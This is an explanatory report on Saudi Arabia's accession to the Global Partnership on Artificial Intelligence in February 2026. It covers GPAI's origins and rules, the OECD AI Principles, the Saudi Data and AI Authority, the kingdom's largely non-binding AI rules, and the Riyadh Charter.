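# Saudi Arabia's accession to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence

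## What was announced in New Delhi, and what GPAI is

In February 2026 Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body in which 46 countries and the European Union work on policy for artificial intelligence (AI). GPAI's secretariat is based at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris. Saudi Arabia is not one of the OECD's 38 member countries. GPAI's members discuss how governments should handle AI, agree on a programme of work, and publish reports, databases and practical tools, but they do not write law. They share a commitment to the OECD AI Principles, the core of a non-binding standard that the OECD adopted in 2019.

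### The announcement

GPAI's ministerial Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the India AI Impact Summit, an international conference that ran from 16 to 20 February. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology hosted the meeting. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, and Bae Kyunghoon, Korea's deputy prime minister, co-chaired it. In their summary statement (GPAI, 2026), they wrote that ministers had welcomed "two new members, Malta and Saudi Arabia". They mentioned the accessions in part of one sentence, as a sign of growing interest in GPAI, and did not say how members had judged either application.

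The Saudi side gave the accession more prominence. Abdullah Al-Ghamdi announced it in a speech at the summit. He is president of the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the state body that represents the kingdom in GPAI. He probably spoke on 19 or 20 February, when the Saudi delegation took part according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Leads Saudi Delegation to India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The state's Saudi Press Agency reported the accession on Saturday 21 February. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relayed the news, along with Al-Ghamdi's description of the accession as proof of Saudi leadership in responsible AI.

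Much of the coverage comes from that one agency. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) and Argaam's *Saudi Arabia joins AI global partnership* (2026) both credit it, so their agreement adds little. The independent confirmation comes from the co-chairs' statement and the OECD's list of members in *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Al-Ghamdi said in New Delhi that Saudi Arabia was the first Arab country to join, as did the headline of Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026). The OECD's list supports this, since it includes no other Arab state. The only other members from the Middle East are Israel and Türkiye.

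On 13 February, a week before the Council met, Malta's government announced in *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) that GPAI had formally accepted its application. Under GPAI's rules, the Plenary, a working body of all the members, decides who may join, and the ministers in the Council then welcome the new members. If GPAI followed these rules for Saudi Arabia too, its members had approved the accession before it was made public at the New Delhi meeting.

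### From a G7 proposal to a partnership with the OECD

GPAI began as a Canadian and French idea within the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron issued a joint statement on AI shortly before the 2018 G7 summit, and that December their governments announced a mandate for an "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence". In May 2019 they released a draft declaration of values that would commit participants to ground AI in human rights and to "promote and protect democratic values, processes and institutions" (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019). By then, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest.

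The project had its present name by August 2019, when the G7 leaders met at Biarritz with the leaders of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa. They made only a weak commitment in the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), where they "acknowledge" the Global Partnership on AI, among other initiatives, as a proposal by Canada and France.

The partnership started slowly partly because the United States objected that too much attention to regulation would hamper American innovation. It changed its position in 2020. According to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*, officials had apparently concluded that staying out would leave China too much influence in the group. (China is not a member today.) On 28 May 2020, in a declaration mostly about COVID-19, the G7 science and technology ministers committed to launching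 the partnership.

GPAI was launched on 15 June 2020 with fifteen founding members: the seven G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, India, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore and Slovenia. Saudi press reports say the G7 launched GPAI. The idea did come from the G7, but eight of the fifteen founders were not G7 countries. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) tied the founders' support for AI to respect for human rights, basic freedoms and "our shared democratic values", and referred to the OECD's standard for the detail. The founders adopted this language before there was any question of admitting a monarchy without an elected national legislature.

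GPAI's founders wanted to close a gap between theory and practice by having experts from industry, universities, civil society and government work on applied projects. They set up working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD hosted the secretariat, and centres in Montréal and Paris supported the experts. A third centre later opened in Tokyo.

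Over the same years, the OECD was developing its own work on AI. It opened an online AI Policy Observatory and a network of experts in 2020, and created a working party of governments on AI governance in 2022. GPAI and the OECD's own AI work thus had separate experts and meetings, but both drew on the OECD's resources. In July 2024, after talks on a new agreement for hosting GPAI's secretariat had failed, the members merged the two. They announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July and kept the GPAI name. The OECD (2024) said that the enlarged partnership would seek new members, including developing and emerging economies, provided that they were committed to the OECD's standard.

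The merger brought every OECD country into GPAI and put all members on an "equal footing". In a concept note for the merger, GPAI (2024) defines this to mean that there are to be no distinctions between members in any aspect of the partnership's operation, whether or not they belong to the OECD. So Saudi Arabia has the same standing within GPAI as France or the United States. But GPAI works under the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the OECD's overall budget, over which non-OECD countries have no say.

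### Who decides what

Most of the power in GPAI lies with the Plenary, which includes all members and meets at least twice a year. It sets the work programme and budget, decides on new members and approves reports for publication. It decides by consensus, so a decision passes if no member objects, either in the meeting or in writing between meetings. Representatives of business, trade unions, civil society and technical specialists attend as observers and can argue for or against a proposal but cannot block it. Since February 2026, the Saudi government, like other member governments, has been able to block new applicants and texts.

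Ministers represent the same members on the Council. GPAI plans for the Council to meet about once a year, with the country holding the chair paying for the meeting. The ministers set the general direction of the work and endorse what the Plenary has done, for example by launching a report or welcoming a member.

Between Plenary meetings, a smaller Steering Group prepares the agendas, the work programme and the membership proposals. The concept note suggests that it meet monthly. The Plenary appoints the group each year from interested governments, together with the European Union, the observers' constituencies and the expert centres. The group cannot make decisions, but it drafts proposals for 46 governments and presumably has some influence over what they discuss.

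GPAI also has an expert community, which the OECD puts at more than 500 specialists from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Members nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others to balance disciplines, regions and gender. Canada, France and Japan each fund one of the three centres that support these experts with pilots and practical projects. Any member may name a national AI institute to take part.

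A typical report shows how the parts fit together:

1. The secretariat drafts an outline with experts in the field, following the agreed work programme.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline, and the Plenary comments on the revised version.
3. The secretariat writes the full text in consultation with the experts.
4. The Plenary approves the text and releases it, and the report appears with the logos of both GPAI and the OECD.

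Experts may also run projects outside the work programme. These receive no money from GPAI's budget, members have three weeks to comment, and the results appear under a separate, affiliated brand. A publication under GPAI's own name is therefore one that no member government chose to block. This gives it some diplomatic weight, but probably also makes sharp criticism of a member less likely.

### Counting the members

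Reports of the accession give different totals for GPAI's membership. Asharq Al-Awsat wrote of "over 40 nations" and Arab News of more than 40 countries, while Argaam gave 46. A press release from Malta's Ministry for the Economy, Enterprise and Strategic Projects gave 44. Digital Watch's older *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists 29 members, the total from before the merger.

All of these counts can be right, because they refer to different dates or are vague. According to the OECD, the merger joined its 38 member countries with six GPAI members from outside the OECD, which made 44. Malta and Saudi Arabia bring the number to 46.

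| Date | Total | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 15 | 14 countries and the European Union |
| Before July 2024 | 29 | GPAI's members before the merger |
| July 2024 | 44 countries | 38 OECD countries, plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore |
| February 2026 | 46 countries | The same 44, plus Malta and Saudi Arabia |

The founders counted the European Union among their fifteen members, but the totals of 44 and 46 include only countries. The European Union also takes part, under a protocol to the OECD's founding convention, so the full list has 47 names.

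Saudi Arabia is one of only eight member countries from outside the OECD. Senegal is the only African member.

### The OECD AI Principles

GPAI is based on the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, after a group of more than 50 experts drafted a first version over four meetings. The OECD describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, G20 leaders, including Saudi Arabia's, welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which were drawn from the Recommendation.

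The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the standard covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It now defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In May 2024 it added language on misinformation, misuse and the environment, and called for ways to override or shut down a system that behaves dangerously. The OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents at that point, including the European Union.

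The heart of the Recommendation is five "values-based" principles. In plain words they come to this:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet. Those who build and use it should aim to widen opportunity, reduce inequality and protect the environment.
2. AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The text names non-discrimination, freedom, dignity, privacy and labour rights, and it asks for human oversight and for safeguards against misuse. Efforts against AI-driven disinformation must respect freedom of expression.
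3. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system. They should be able to get an understandable account of how it reached a result where this is feasible, and those whom the result harms should be able to challenge it.
4. AI systems should be secure and safe throughout their working lives, including under foreseeable misuse. If one starts to cause undue harm, people should be able to override it, repair it or switch it off.
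5. Those who develop and operate AI should answer for it. They should keep records of data and decisions so that others can trace what happened, and they should manage risks at every stage.

These principles apply to "AI actors", meaning any organisation or individual with an active role in the life of an AI system, including those that deploy or operate one. A ministry that runs a face-recognition system seems to fit that definition as much as the company that sold it. The Recommendation therefore addresses governments both as users of AI and as policymakers.

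The Recommendation also makes five separate points for policymakers. It calls on governments to invest in research; support the data, computing and other infrastructure that AI needs; shape rules that encourage innovation and work across borders; prepare workers for change; and co-operate internationally. Most governments with an AI strategy would find little to object to in these. Of the five principles, the second, on rights and democratic values, is the demanding one for a state such as Saudi Arabia. The Recommendation says the principles should be taken as a whole, so a government cannot adopt the other four and leave that one aside.

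The OECD Recommendation is a political commitment that is not legally binding, though adherents are expected to "do their best to implement" it. Some other OECD instruments are binding, such as Decisions, which oblige all members that did not abstain. Much of the Recommendation's wording also leaves room for judgement, because governments and companies are to act "as appropriate", "where technically feasible", or in line with the state of the art.

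Follow-up is also light. An OECD committee must report on how the Recommendation is working, first within five years of its latest revision and then at least every ten years. The text has no complaints procedure and no penalty for adherents that ignore it. A political commitment still gives other governments, and a country's own critics, an agreed text to cite against it. Adherence is also one of the conditions for joining GPAI.

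### SDAIA, the kingdom's representative

SDAIA, based in Riyadh, represents Saudi Arabia in GPAI. A royal order created it on 30 August 2019, after the OECD had adopted its Principles. According to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025), it has sole responsibility for national data, provides cloud services and develops the national strategies for data and AI.

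Saudipedia also calls SDAIA an independent government entity. It stands outside the ministries, but the royal order, reproduced in Amlak's *Royal Decrees*, linked it directly to the prime minister and made the deputy prime minister chairman of its board. SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) lists King Salman as prime minister and his son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, as deputy prime minister and chairman of SDAIA. By February 2026, according to the Saudi daily Okaz's report of the accession, the crown prince was both prime minister and chairman, so SDAIA now answers to the man who chairs its board. Al-Ghamdi, who made the announcement in New Delhi, is SDAIA's president.

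Security officials were prominent on SDAIA's board from the start. Ajel's *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019) lists eight members of the first board. Four held security posts: the interior minister, the national security adviser, the chief of general intelligence and the head of state security. The other four were the ministers of finance, of trade and investment, of economy and planning, and of communications, who held economic or technology posts.

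## How a country joins GPAI, and how Saudi Arabia qualified

To join GPAI, a government must meet three conditions, agree to pay annual dues, and win approval in a decision that any existing member can veto. Saudi Arabia and Malta were the first countries to join this way after the merger of July 2024. The other 44 member countries entered the enlarged partnership through the merger, without applying.

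### The three conditions

The OECD requires new members to "meet and sustain" the following:

1. They commit to the values in the OECD AI Recommendation by adhering to it.
2. They demonstrate a proactive role in advancing responsible AI, "grounded in human rights", at home and internationally.
3. They demonstrate that they can nominate experts who know enough about AI to inform GPAI's work.

The first condition is easy to check because it depends only on whether a government has adhered to the Recommendation. It is also fairly easy to meet, because the OECD invites all governments to adhere and the Recommendation is not binding.

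The second condition is much harder to apply. The OECD does not define a proactive role, set a minimum, or say what would count against an applicant. It is also unclear how broadly the human rights wording applies. On a narrow reading, members need only ask whether a country's work to promote responsible AI is based on human rights. On a wider reading, they should also ask how the state uses AI on its own population, because the condition covers the domestic level as well as the international one. The choice matters for Saudi Arabia because its human rights record is the main ground for objecting to its membership.

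The third condition looks modest because an applicant only has to show that it could put forward suitable people, and the condition doesn't set a number.

New members from outside the OECD also commit to dues of EUR 20,000 a year. GPAI's concept note for the merger exempts OECD countries because they already contribute to the OECD's core budget for AI, which provides most of the secretariat's funding. Saudi Arabia and Malta therefore pay the fee. Before the merger, members' contributions to the secretariat stood at EUR 54,000. GPAI attributed the reduction to savings from running one secretariat instead of two that overlapped.

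### From an email to an exchange of letters

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The government emails GPAI's secretariat to express interest. It can do this at any time, because GPAI considers applications on a rolling basis.
2. After a preliminary examination, the country may receive an invitation to complete an application form, in which it sets out how it meets the conditions.
3. While the application is pending, GPAI may invite the country to take part in its meetings and activities.
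4. The existing members receive the form as the applicant submitted it, and decide by consensus.
5. If they approve, GPAI invites the country to become a member, and the country and the OECD formalise this in an exchange of letters.

The second step screens candidates privately. A government could express interest, receive no encouragement and drop the matter without the public knowing. The lack of publicly known refusals is therefore weak evidence about how strict GPAI is.

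The fourth step relies heavily on the applicant's own account. Members can consult other evidence, and their embassies and foreign ministries presumably know a fair amount about most applicants. But the published procedure does not provide for the secretariat or anyone else to assess independently whether a country meets the second condition.

### What consensus implies

Because GPAI decides by consensus, any of its 44 member countries could have blocked Saudi Arabia's accession, including those whose governments regularly criticise the kingdom over human rights. No member kept up an objection to the end.

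This is weaker than saying that 44 governments judged Saudi Arabia to have met the conditions. A government with doubts may stay silent because it values its trade with Riyadh, because it thinks the kingdom will behave better inside GPAI than outside, or because it doesn't want to be the only one to object. GPAI has published no record of what its members said, so we can't tell how many had reservations.

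Under GPAI's earlier rules, set out in its *Terms of Reference* (2022), an Executive Council of officials from all the members assessed each application and made a recommendation to the ministers, who decided. If any member objected, a two-thirds majority vote could still admit the applicant.

| | Terms of reference, 2022 | Rules since the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the OECD's values | Adherence to the Recommendation, or endorsement of the same principles in an annex | Adherence to the Recommendation |
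| Responsible AI | Proactive role, "grounded in human rights" | The same |
| Experts | Level of AI expertise in the applicant's region | Applicant's capacity to nominate experts |
| Who decides | Ministers, on the officials' recommendation | The Plenary, after which ministers welcome the member |
| Effect of one objection | A vote, with two-thirds needed to admit | The application fails |

On paper, the present rule is much harder to meet than the old one, because it required Saudi Arabia to have no opponents. GPAI had 29 members before the merger, so under the old rule, if all of them had voted, ten would have had to oppose an applicant to keep it out. With 44 members voting, it would have taken fifteen.

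The first condition is also stricter. By December 2023, eight countries outside the OECD had adhered to the Recommendation: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine (OECD, 2024). India, Senegal and Serbia are not among them, but they joined the merged partnership as members of the old GPAI. They had accepted the principles through GPAI's own terms, which copied the wording of the Recommendation exactly. New applicants cannot qualify this way. Saudi Arabia therefore had to make a formal commitment to the OECD that India, the host of the meeting that welcomed Saudi Arabia, had not made by the end of 2023.

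The older rules were tougher in one respect, though. Officials or the Steering Committee could vote by simple majority to review whether a member was acting consistently with the shared values. The member could respond, and the ministers could then end its membership by a two-thirds vote. An expelled country could reapply, and was to explain what it had done about the concerns.

The concept note for the merger contains no such procedure. New members have to "sustain" the conditions, but the OECD does not say who checks that they do or what happens if they fail. If removing a member also takes consensus, that member could presumably block its own removal. Members therefore probably have the most leverage over an applicant before they admit it, and with Saudi Arabia they have already used that leverage or given it up.

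### The Saudi path, step by step

Saudi Arabia's formal approach to the OECD's standards began with a memorandum of understanding covering 19 policy areas. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann and the Saudi economy minister, Faisal Alibrahim, signed it on 17 January 2024 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the OECD (2024), the memorandum aimed to support Vision 2030, the kingdom's plan for diversifying its economy, and to explore its "potential alignment" with OECD standards.

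The memorandum contributed indirectly to Saudi Arabia's accession by giving both sides a political framework for bringing Saudi policy closer to OECD texts, including the AI Recommendation. It did not by itself meet any of GPAI's three conditions, and it was not the start of an application. The OECD's statement about the signing did not mention AI and took its examples from fields such as energy, education, corporate governance and anti-corruption.

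Saudi Arabia had worked with the OECD since 2005 through a regional initiative for the Middle East and North Africa. By January 2024 it took part in nine OECD committees and adhered to seven of the organisation's legal instruments, so adhering to one more was a familiar step.

A second memorandum, between SDAIA and the OECD, followed in September 2024 and covered monitoring AI incidents. It is relevant to the second condition as an example of international work on responsible AI.

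In 2025, Saudi Arabia met the first requirement for joining GPAI, adherence to the OECD Recommendation. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) reported on 23 June that the OECD had announced the kingdom's adherence, with SDAIA as its representative. The newspaper counted Saudi Arabia among ten adherents from outside the OECD, up from eight in December 2023.

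For the second condition, the best available guide to the Saudi case is the record that Saudi Gazette set out in the same report. At home, SDAIA had issued:

- guidelines on generative AI, one set for the public and one for government bodies
- guidelines on deepfakes
- a framework for adopting AI.

The newspaper also credited SDAIA with the Personal Data Protection Law and with accrediting more than 45 AI companies. The kingdom had been an early adopter of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and had completed UNESCO's assessment of the country's readiness to apply it. SDAIA had contributed to the UN's advisory body on AI and hosted a consultation in Riyadh for its report. The kingdom had also set up the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in Riyadh, under UNESCO's auspices.

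This is a respectable amount of activity, and if the only test were the word "proactive", I would expect few members to have objected.

The list includes less about human rights. The data protection law and the UNESCO texts are the most relevant items, and most of the others are guidelines. The list also comes from coverage of the kingdom's adherence, not from its GPAI application, which may have included other evidence.

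The third condition was probably the easiest for Saudi Arabia to meet, because it could find specialists to nominate through its dedicated AI authority, its UNESCO-linked research centre and its experience of the UN's advisory work. The accession announcements do not name any specialists.

The ministers welcomed Saudi Arabia at their meeting in New Delhi in February 2026. The co-chairs' summary of the meeting describes expanding the membership "on the basis of shared values" as an important objective (GPAI, 2026), which implies that members regarded Saudi Arabia as sharing those values.

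Several pieces of the story are not public:

- the date on which Saudi Arabia first expressed interest
- its application form, and the evidence in it on human rights
- the date of the members' decision, and whether they took it in a meeting or in writing
- any reservations that members or observers raised
- the letters that the kingdom and the OECD exchanged.

If the members applied the first condition strictly, they must have approved the application in the nearly eight months between the news of Saudi adherence and the welcome in New Delhi. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in GPAI Paris Meeting for First Time as Member* (2026) dates the country's first appearance as a member to the Plenary of June 2026, but it may have attended earlier meetings as an applicant or guest.

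### Malta, the other new member

Malta joined under the same rules. Like Saudi Arabia, it is outside the OECD and pays the dues. It had adhered to the Recommendation by December 2023, at least two years before it joined GPAI. The Saudi interval was much shorter, but neither government has said when it applied, so the difference is not evidence that GPAI rushed the Saudi application.

Malta was a less surprising candidate than Saudi Arabia because it is a member of the European Union. Its Ministry for the Economy, Enterprise and Strategic Projects credited the accession to groundwork by the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, the country's technology regulator. Kenneth Brincat, the authority's chief executive, said the accession recognised what Malta had built in digital regulation, innovation and literacy. The Saudi argument was similar, and also relied mainly on a specialised state body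 and its output.

The two governments described GPAI differently. The Maltese ministry wrote of aligning innovation with human rights and democratic values. The Saudi Press Agency's account, as Asharq Al-Awsat relayed it in February, referred to responsible, reliable and ethical AI but did not mention human rights or democracy. GPAI's co-chairs made no such distinction when they welcomed the two countries.

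### In what sense Saudi Arabia was first

According to Zawya (2026), Al-Ghamdi claimed only that Saudi Arabia was the first Arab country to join GPAI, which is correct. Egypt committed to the OECD AI Principles in 2021, four years before Saudi Arabia, and the OECD describes it as the first Arab and African country to adhere to the Recommendation.

Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had all adhered by the end of 2023, but none of them is on GPAI's list of members, so adherence does not lead automatically to membership. These governments may never have applied, or they may have applied without success. No public information shows which.

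The OECD has published a full review of how Egypt puts the principles into practice, which analyses gaps and compares Egypt with other countries. The Saudi announcements of 2025 and 2026 do not mention an equivalent review of the kingdom. On the published evidence, Egypt has been examined more closely against the OECD's standard than Saudi Arabia has, but it remains outside GPAI.

No other Arab state appears to have joined since. The OECD's member list included no others in July 2026, and in September its history of the partnership still listed Malta and Saudi Arabia as the newest members. Another Arab government could have an application pending, since the OECD does not list applicants, but none seems to have announced one.

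### What members may do, and what they owe

Saudi Arabia's most important right is its place in the Plenary, which lets it veto new applicants, including other Arab countries. 44 governments had the same veto over Saudi Arabia's own application.

The kingdom can also nominate experts at any time. GPAI takes nominations according to the needs of its programme and does not plan to limit how long experts serve. Saudi Arabia can also name national AI institutes if they are public research organisations or private non-profit ones with substantial AI research. ICAIRE might be a candidate, depending on its legal form.

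On the ordinary timetable, Saudi Arabia can first join the Steering Group in 2027. Under the concept note, the Plenary chooses each year's group at its last meeting of the previous year, so it would have chosen the 2026 group before it welcomed Saudi Arabia in February. The same timetable applies to the chair, which any member country may hold if the others agree. A Saudi chair would lead the Plenary, the Steering Group and the Council.

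Membership could also make Saudi nationals eligible for jobs in the secretariat. When GPAI's members approved the merger, the OECD was arranging to open these jobs to nationals of all GPAI member countries, with selection on merit. Saudis hired this way could help draft GPAI's reports as OECD officials, even though their country is not an OECD member.

In return, Saudi Arabia must pay the annual dues and keep meeting the three conditions. Extra contributions are voluntary. The concept note does not require members to report on their own use of AI or accept inspections, and the 2022 terms stated that membership created no legally binding rights or obligations. The merger documents do not repeat that statement, but they do not set out any legal duty in its place.

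## The Saudi government's case for joining

When Al-Ghamdi announced the accession in New Delhi, he and the Saudi Press Agency said that GPAI membership would give the kingdom a say in international AI standards, give the Middle East a voice, raise foreign investors' confidence, and advance the aims of Vision 2030. As evidence that the kingdom deserved its place, they mainly cited its third-place ranking in an OECD database of AI policies.

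### The four reasons

Saudi Arabia expects to "actively shape international AI standards", according to Asharq Al-Awsat. GPAI's rules give the kingdom some say, through its experts and its veto, in how GPAI interprets the OECD AI Principles, but no vote on the Principles themselves, which OECD member countries adopt and revise.

Al-Ghamdi said that accession would extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East, align regional priorities with international standards, and reinforce the Riyadh Charter, a text on AI ethics that SDAIA launched in 2024 with the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO). As the only Arab member, Saudi Arabia will often speak for the region in practice. It has done some regional work, including workshops with the Gulf states and the Arab League on tools for ethical assessment, which Al-Ghamdi described in Saudi Gazette's *Saudi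 Arabia third country in the world to join OECD's AI Policy* (2024). But the reports of the New Delhi speech mention no mandate from other Arab governments. Several of these governments have their own views, and ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) lists AI ethics codes or strategies from Egypt, Jordan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

The government argues that membership will draw "high-quality global investments" into the kingdom's "robust regulatory environment". Its reasoning is presumably that foreign companies prefer rules like the ones they know, and that GPAI's members have in effect vouched for the Saudi ones. This is plausible, but the announcement gave no evidence that any investor pays attention to GPAI membership. The argument also depends on how robust the rules are.

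Vision 2030 is the broadest of the four. The government wants to develop advanced technology at home and raise the digital economy's share of national output. According to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), the national AI strategy aims to place the kingdom among the world's top 15 AI nations, attract around $20 billion in data and AI investment, train 20,000 specialists and support 300 start-ups, all by 2030. DGA Group, a consultancy that advises companies operating in the kingdom, attributes the current urgency to the limits of expensive construction projects and to a recent regional conflict that has added to budget pressure. In March 2026, weeks after the accession, the government declared 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence".

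GPAI does not give its members money or technology, so membership can serve these economic aims only indirectly, through contacts, expertise and reputation.

### What the third-place ranking counts

The ranking measures how many entries a country has in the database. It does not measure how good the policies are.

The Saudi wording in February 2026 was fairly careful. Saudi Gazette (2026) reported that the kingdom "ranks third globally in contributions" to the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, having submitted more than 60 policies. When Al-Ghamdi first announced in December 2024 that the kingdom ranked third, behind the United States and the United Kingdom, press reports made stronger claims. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA President* said the ranking reflected the kingdom's "outstanding efforts in AI regulation". Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks third in global AI policy review, behind US, UK* (2024) described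 it as the result of a review, and Saudi Gazette incorrectly reported that Saudi Arabia was the third country to "join" the observatory.

The way the database works supports the modest reading. Each government appoints one or more contact points, who fill in an online survey about their country's AI initiatives. The OECD's guidance tells them to report which of its principles an initiative addresses, what it costs and whether anyone has evaluated it. An initiative must concern AI, and a government should normally lead it or take part in it. The guidance describes no scoring and sets no minimum standard of quality. OECD analysts also add and update entries, but that does not amount to grading the policies.

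More than 60 entries is still a large number. The OECD has put the whole database at over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, an average of roughly 16 each. The Saudi total shows that SDAIA reports diligently and that the kingdom has many AI programmes.

A typical entry is the OECD's *One Million Saudi in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes a scheme, launched in September 2024, to teach a million citizens what AI is and how to use it. The Saudi contact point added the entry in August 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it four weeks later. The scheme regulates nothing, and the database classes it as non-binding and, oddly, as an initiative "to promote data access and sharing".

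Other Saudi entries are just as varied. OECD's *AI initiatives from Saudi Arabia* lists the national strategy and principles for AI in the media alongside a translation assistant for pilgrims and a tool that summarises foreign news about medical device rules. OECD's *International AI Olympiad* (2025) describes a student contest. A country could rise in this ranking by listing more projects without changing any of its rules.

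### Which Saudi AI rules are binding

Saudi Arabia has many documents about AI, but CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a law firm's guide, reported in May 2026 that the kingdom had no AI-specific law and had not announced a formal process for enacting one. The kingdom's general data protection law is binding and covers AI systems that process personal data.

| Instrument | Status | Binding? |
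|---|---|---|
| AI Ethics Principles | Published in 2022, new version in 2023 | No |
| Generative AI guidelines | Published | No |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | Published in 2026 | No |
| AI Cybersecurity Guidelines | Draft; consultation to 5 August 2026 | No |
| AI-First Policy, for government bodies | Draft; consultation to 28 July 2026 | Unclear |
| Responsible AI Policy | Draft; still under development on 8 September 2026 | Yes, if adopted |
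| Global AI Hub Law, on hosting foreign data | Draft of April 2025; not enacted by May 2026 | Yes, if enacted |

The AI Ethics Principles are the foundation of the system. Al-Eqtisadiah's *منتدى أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي يبحث حوكمة القطاع من الرياض* (2026) lists seven of them:

- integrity and fairness
- security
- humanity
- social and environmental benefit
- reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability
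- accountability and responsibility.

Most of these principles have a close counterpart in the OECD's text. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* explains that they apply to anyone who designs, deploys or uses an AI system, and even to people affected by one.

Lawyers describe SDAIA's power to enforce the Principles differently. According to Morrison Foerster's *Saudi Arabia*, the Principles give SDAIA the role of regulator, supervisor and enforcer, and require bodies that adopt them to appoint people to look after AI ethics. In *Artificial Intelligence Law Saudi Arabia*, Latham & Watkins considers the Principles not legally binding and knows of no specific power to enforce them. These accounts are compatible, since a document can describe an enforcer without creating penalties. Latham & Watkins adds that a company that ignores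 the Principles could still break a law, such as the one on data protection.

The generative AI guidelines have even less force. They advise on using tools such as ChatGPT responsibly, and CMS classes them as non-binding.

The risk management framework gives organisations a method for identifying, scoring and treating AI risks according to their likelihood and severity. SDAIA launched it on 14 July 2026, according to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026), although Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* dates the framework's publication to April. DGA Group expects non-binding texts such as this one to lead eventually to binding rules.

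The draft Global AI Hub Law would mainly create "data embassies", centres on Saudi soil where foreign data would stay under the legal protection of a foreign country, as Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes. The draft could matter a great deal to investors, but despite its name, it would not regulate how anyone builds or uses AI.

The Responsible AI Policy would make the biggest difference. In April 2026, SDAIA opened a consultation on the draft, which covers government bodies, companies, non-profit organisations and individuals. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation on draft Responsible AI* (2026), developers' main duties would be to watermark all AI outputs, take steps against bias, and build in features that help users understand a system's decisions. DGA Group adds that the policy would sort systems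 by risk, require their registration and provide for audits.

The OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), the entry in the policy database, classed the draft on 8 September 2026 as binding but "proposed or under development". According to the entry, an "enforceable framework" is to come from later regulations and compliance mechanisms, so adoption might not bring penalties straight away. The entry also lists "early outcomes", including greater awareness of AI governance, from a policy that the government had not yet adopted, which is another reason not to treat the database as an assessment.

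As of September 2026, Saudi Arabia's main AI-specific texts were either voluntary or still in draft, so calling the system "robust" overstates its strength. Other countries also rely on guidance, however, and the OECD Recommendation is itself non-binding. Some investors may prefer light rules.

### The Riyadh Charter

The Riyadh Charter is the most distinctive part of the Saudi case because the OECD's members had not already written something like it. ICESCO began work in December 2022, when its Executive Council asked it to prepare an AI charter for the Islamic world. It held regional workshops in Muscat and Rabat, SDAIA helped finalise the text, and the two bodies launched the charter at a summit in Riyadh in September 2024.

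ICESCO describes four groups of principles:

1. Overarching principles: AI should be relevant to society's needs, resilient, and introduced with "precautionary prudence".
2. Principles for design: systems should respect human dignity, fairness, well-being and solidarity.
3. Principles for conduct: the people who make and use AI should be wise, responsible, competent and reliable.
4. Principles for governance: humans should keep control, institutions should answer for the effects of AI, and people whom it harms should have access to redress and compensation.

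The charter also recommends practical steps, such as training programmes, a network of research centres and an annual meeting of ministers. ICESCO's preparatory work describes it as an ethical charter meant to teach and raise awareness.

The Riyadh Charter has broad formal backing. ICESCO's 53 member states approved it unanimously, as Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025) reported after an Executive Council session in Tunisia. In *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World*, ICESCO and SDAIA (2026) also cite support from Islamic scholars, reporting that a session of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of experts in Islamic law, highlighted the charter as a moral compass for AI. ICESCO and SDAIA sponsor the charter, so their account of its reception calls for some caution, but the vote of the 53 states is a matter of record.

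The charter has taken longer to put into practice. On 16 December 2025, fifteen months after its launch, ICESCO (2025) announced an agreement with SDAIA to adopt and implement it. An SDAIA spokesman has since said that a new AI index will turn the charter's principles into indicators for measuring countries' progress, according to Leaders MENA.

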